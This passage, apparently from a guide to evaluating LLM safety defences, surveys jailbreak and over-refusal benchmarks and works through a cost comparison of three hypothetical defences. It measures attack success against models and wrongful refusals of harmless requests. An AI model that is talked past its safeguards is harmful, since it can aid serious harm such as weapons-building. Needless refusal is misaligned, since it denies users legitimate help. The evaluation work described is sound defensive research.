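No single benchmark has replaced them, and Luo and Han still used both in 2026, but several newer ones fix particular faults. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, is larger. GuidedBench keeps only requests that current models refuse when asked directly and that have a clear answer for a judge to check. For over-refusal, CoCoNot is a bigger test than XSTest, with 1,306 relevant prompts compared with 250 harmless ones.

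ReliableBench consists of the 41 HarmBench requests on which judges did best. Using only these requests raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%, though some of that gain is probably because the requests were selected by the same scores. The selection may also drop harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. ReliableBench's companion, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 answers that most judges misclassify, so researchers can test a judge before relying on it.

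### Choosing between three hypothetical defences

Suppose a company handles a million requests at two cents each, and 100 of them are attacks. It estimates that each wrongly refused request costs it a dollar in lost business. A test that followed the six rules gave these results for three invented defences:

| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 900% | 1% | 25% |
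| Attack success rate | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| Over-refusal | 3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Cost of added computation | $180,000 | $200 | $5,000 |
| Cost of wrong refusals | $30,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Defence A is worse than the other two on every measure, so the company can reject it without knowing anything about its traffic. Defence C costs $8,800 more than B and stops four more attacks, so it is the better choice only if a successful attack does more than $2,200 of damage.

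That threshold depends on how common attacks are:

| Share of requests that are attacks | Damage per successful attack above which C is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $220,000 |

For a recipe assistant, a successful attack might result in an embarrassing screenshot and $100 of staff time. Defence B would then be better if fewer than about one request in 450 was an attack. For a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, the possible damage is so great that C would be better even if only one request in a million was an attack.

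The answer also depends on how well the company knows the success rates. If the 5% and 1% came from 100 attack prompts each, the true difference could be from about −1 to 10 points. For one attack in 10,000 requests, the threshold falls to $880 if the difference is 10 points and rises to $8,800 if it is 1 point. If the difference is below zero, C has no advantage.

The case for C is stronger when attackers keep trying. If each of the 100 attackers makes ten independent tries, 40 get past B and about 10 get past C. The extra $8,800 then stops about 30 attackers, so C is worth buying if each success would do more than about $290 of damage.
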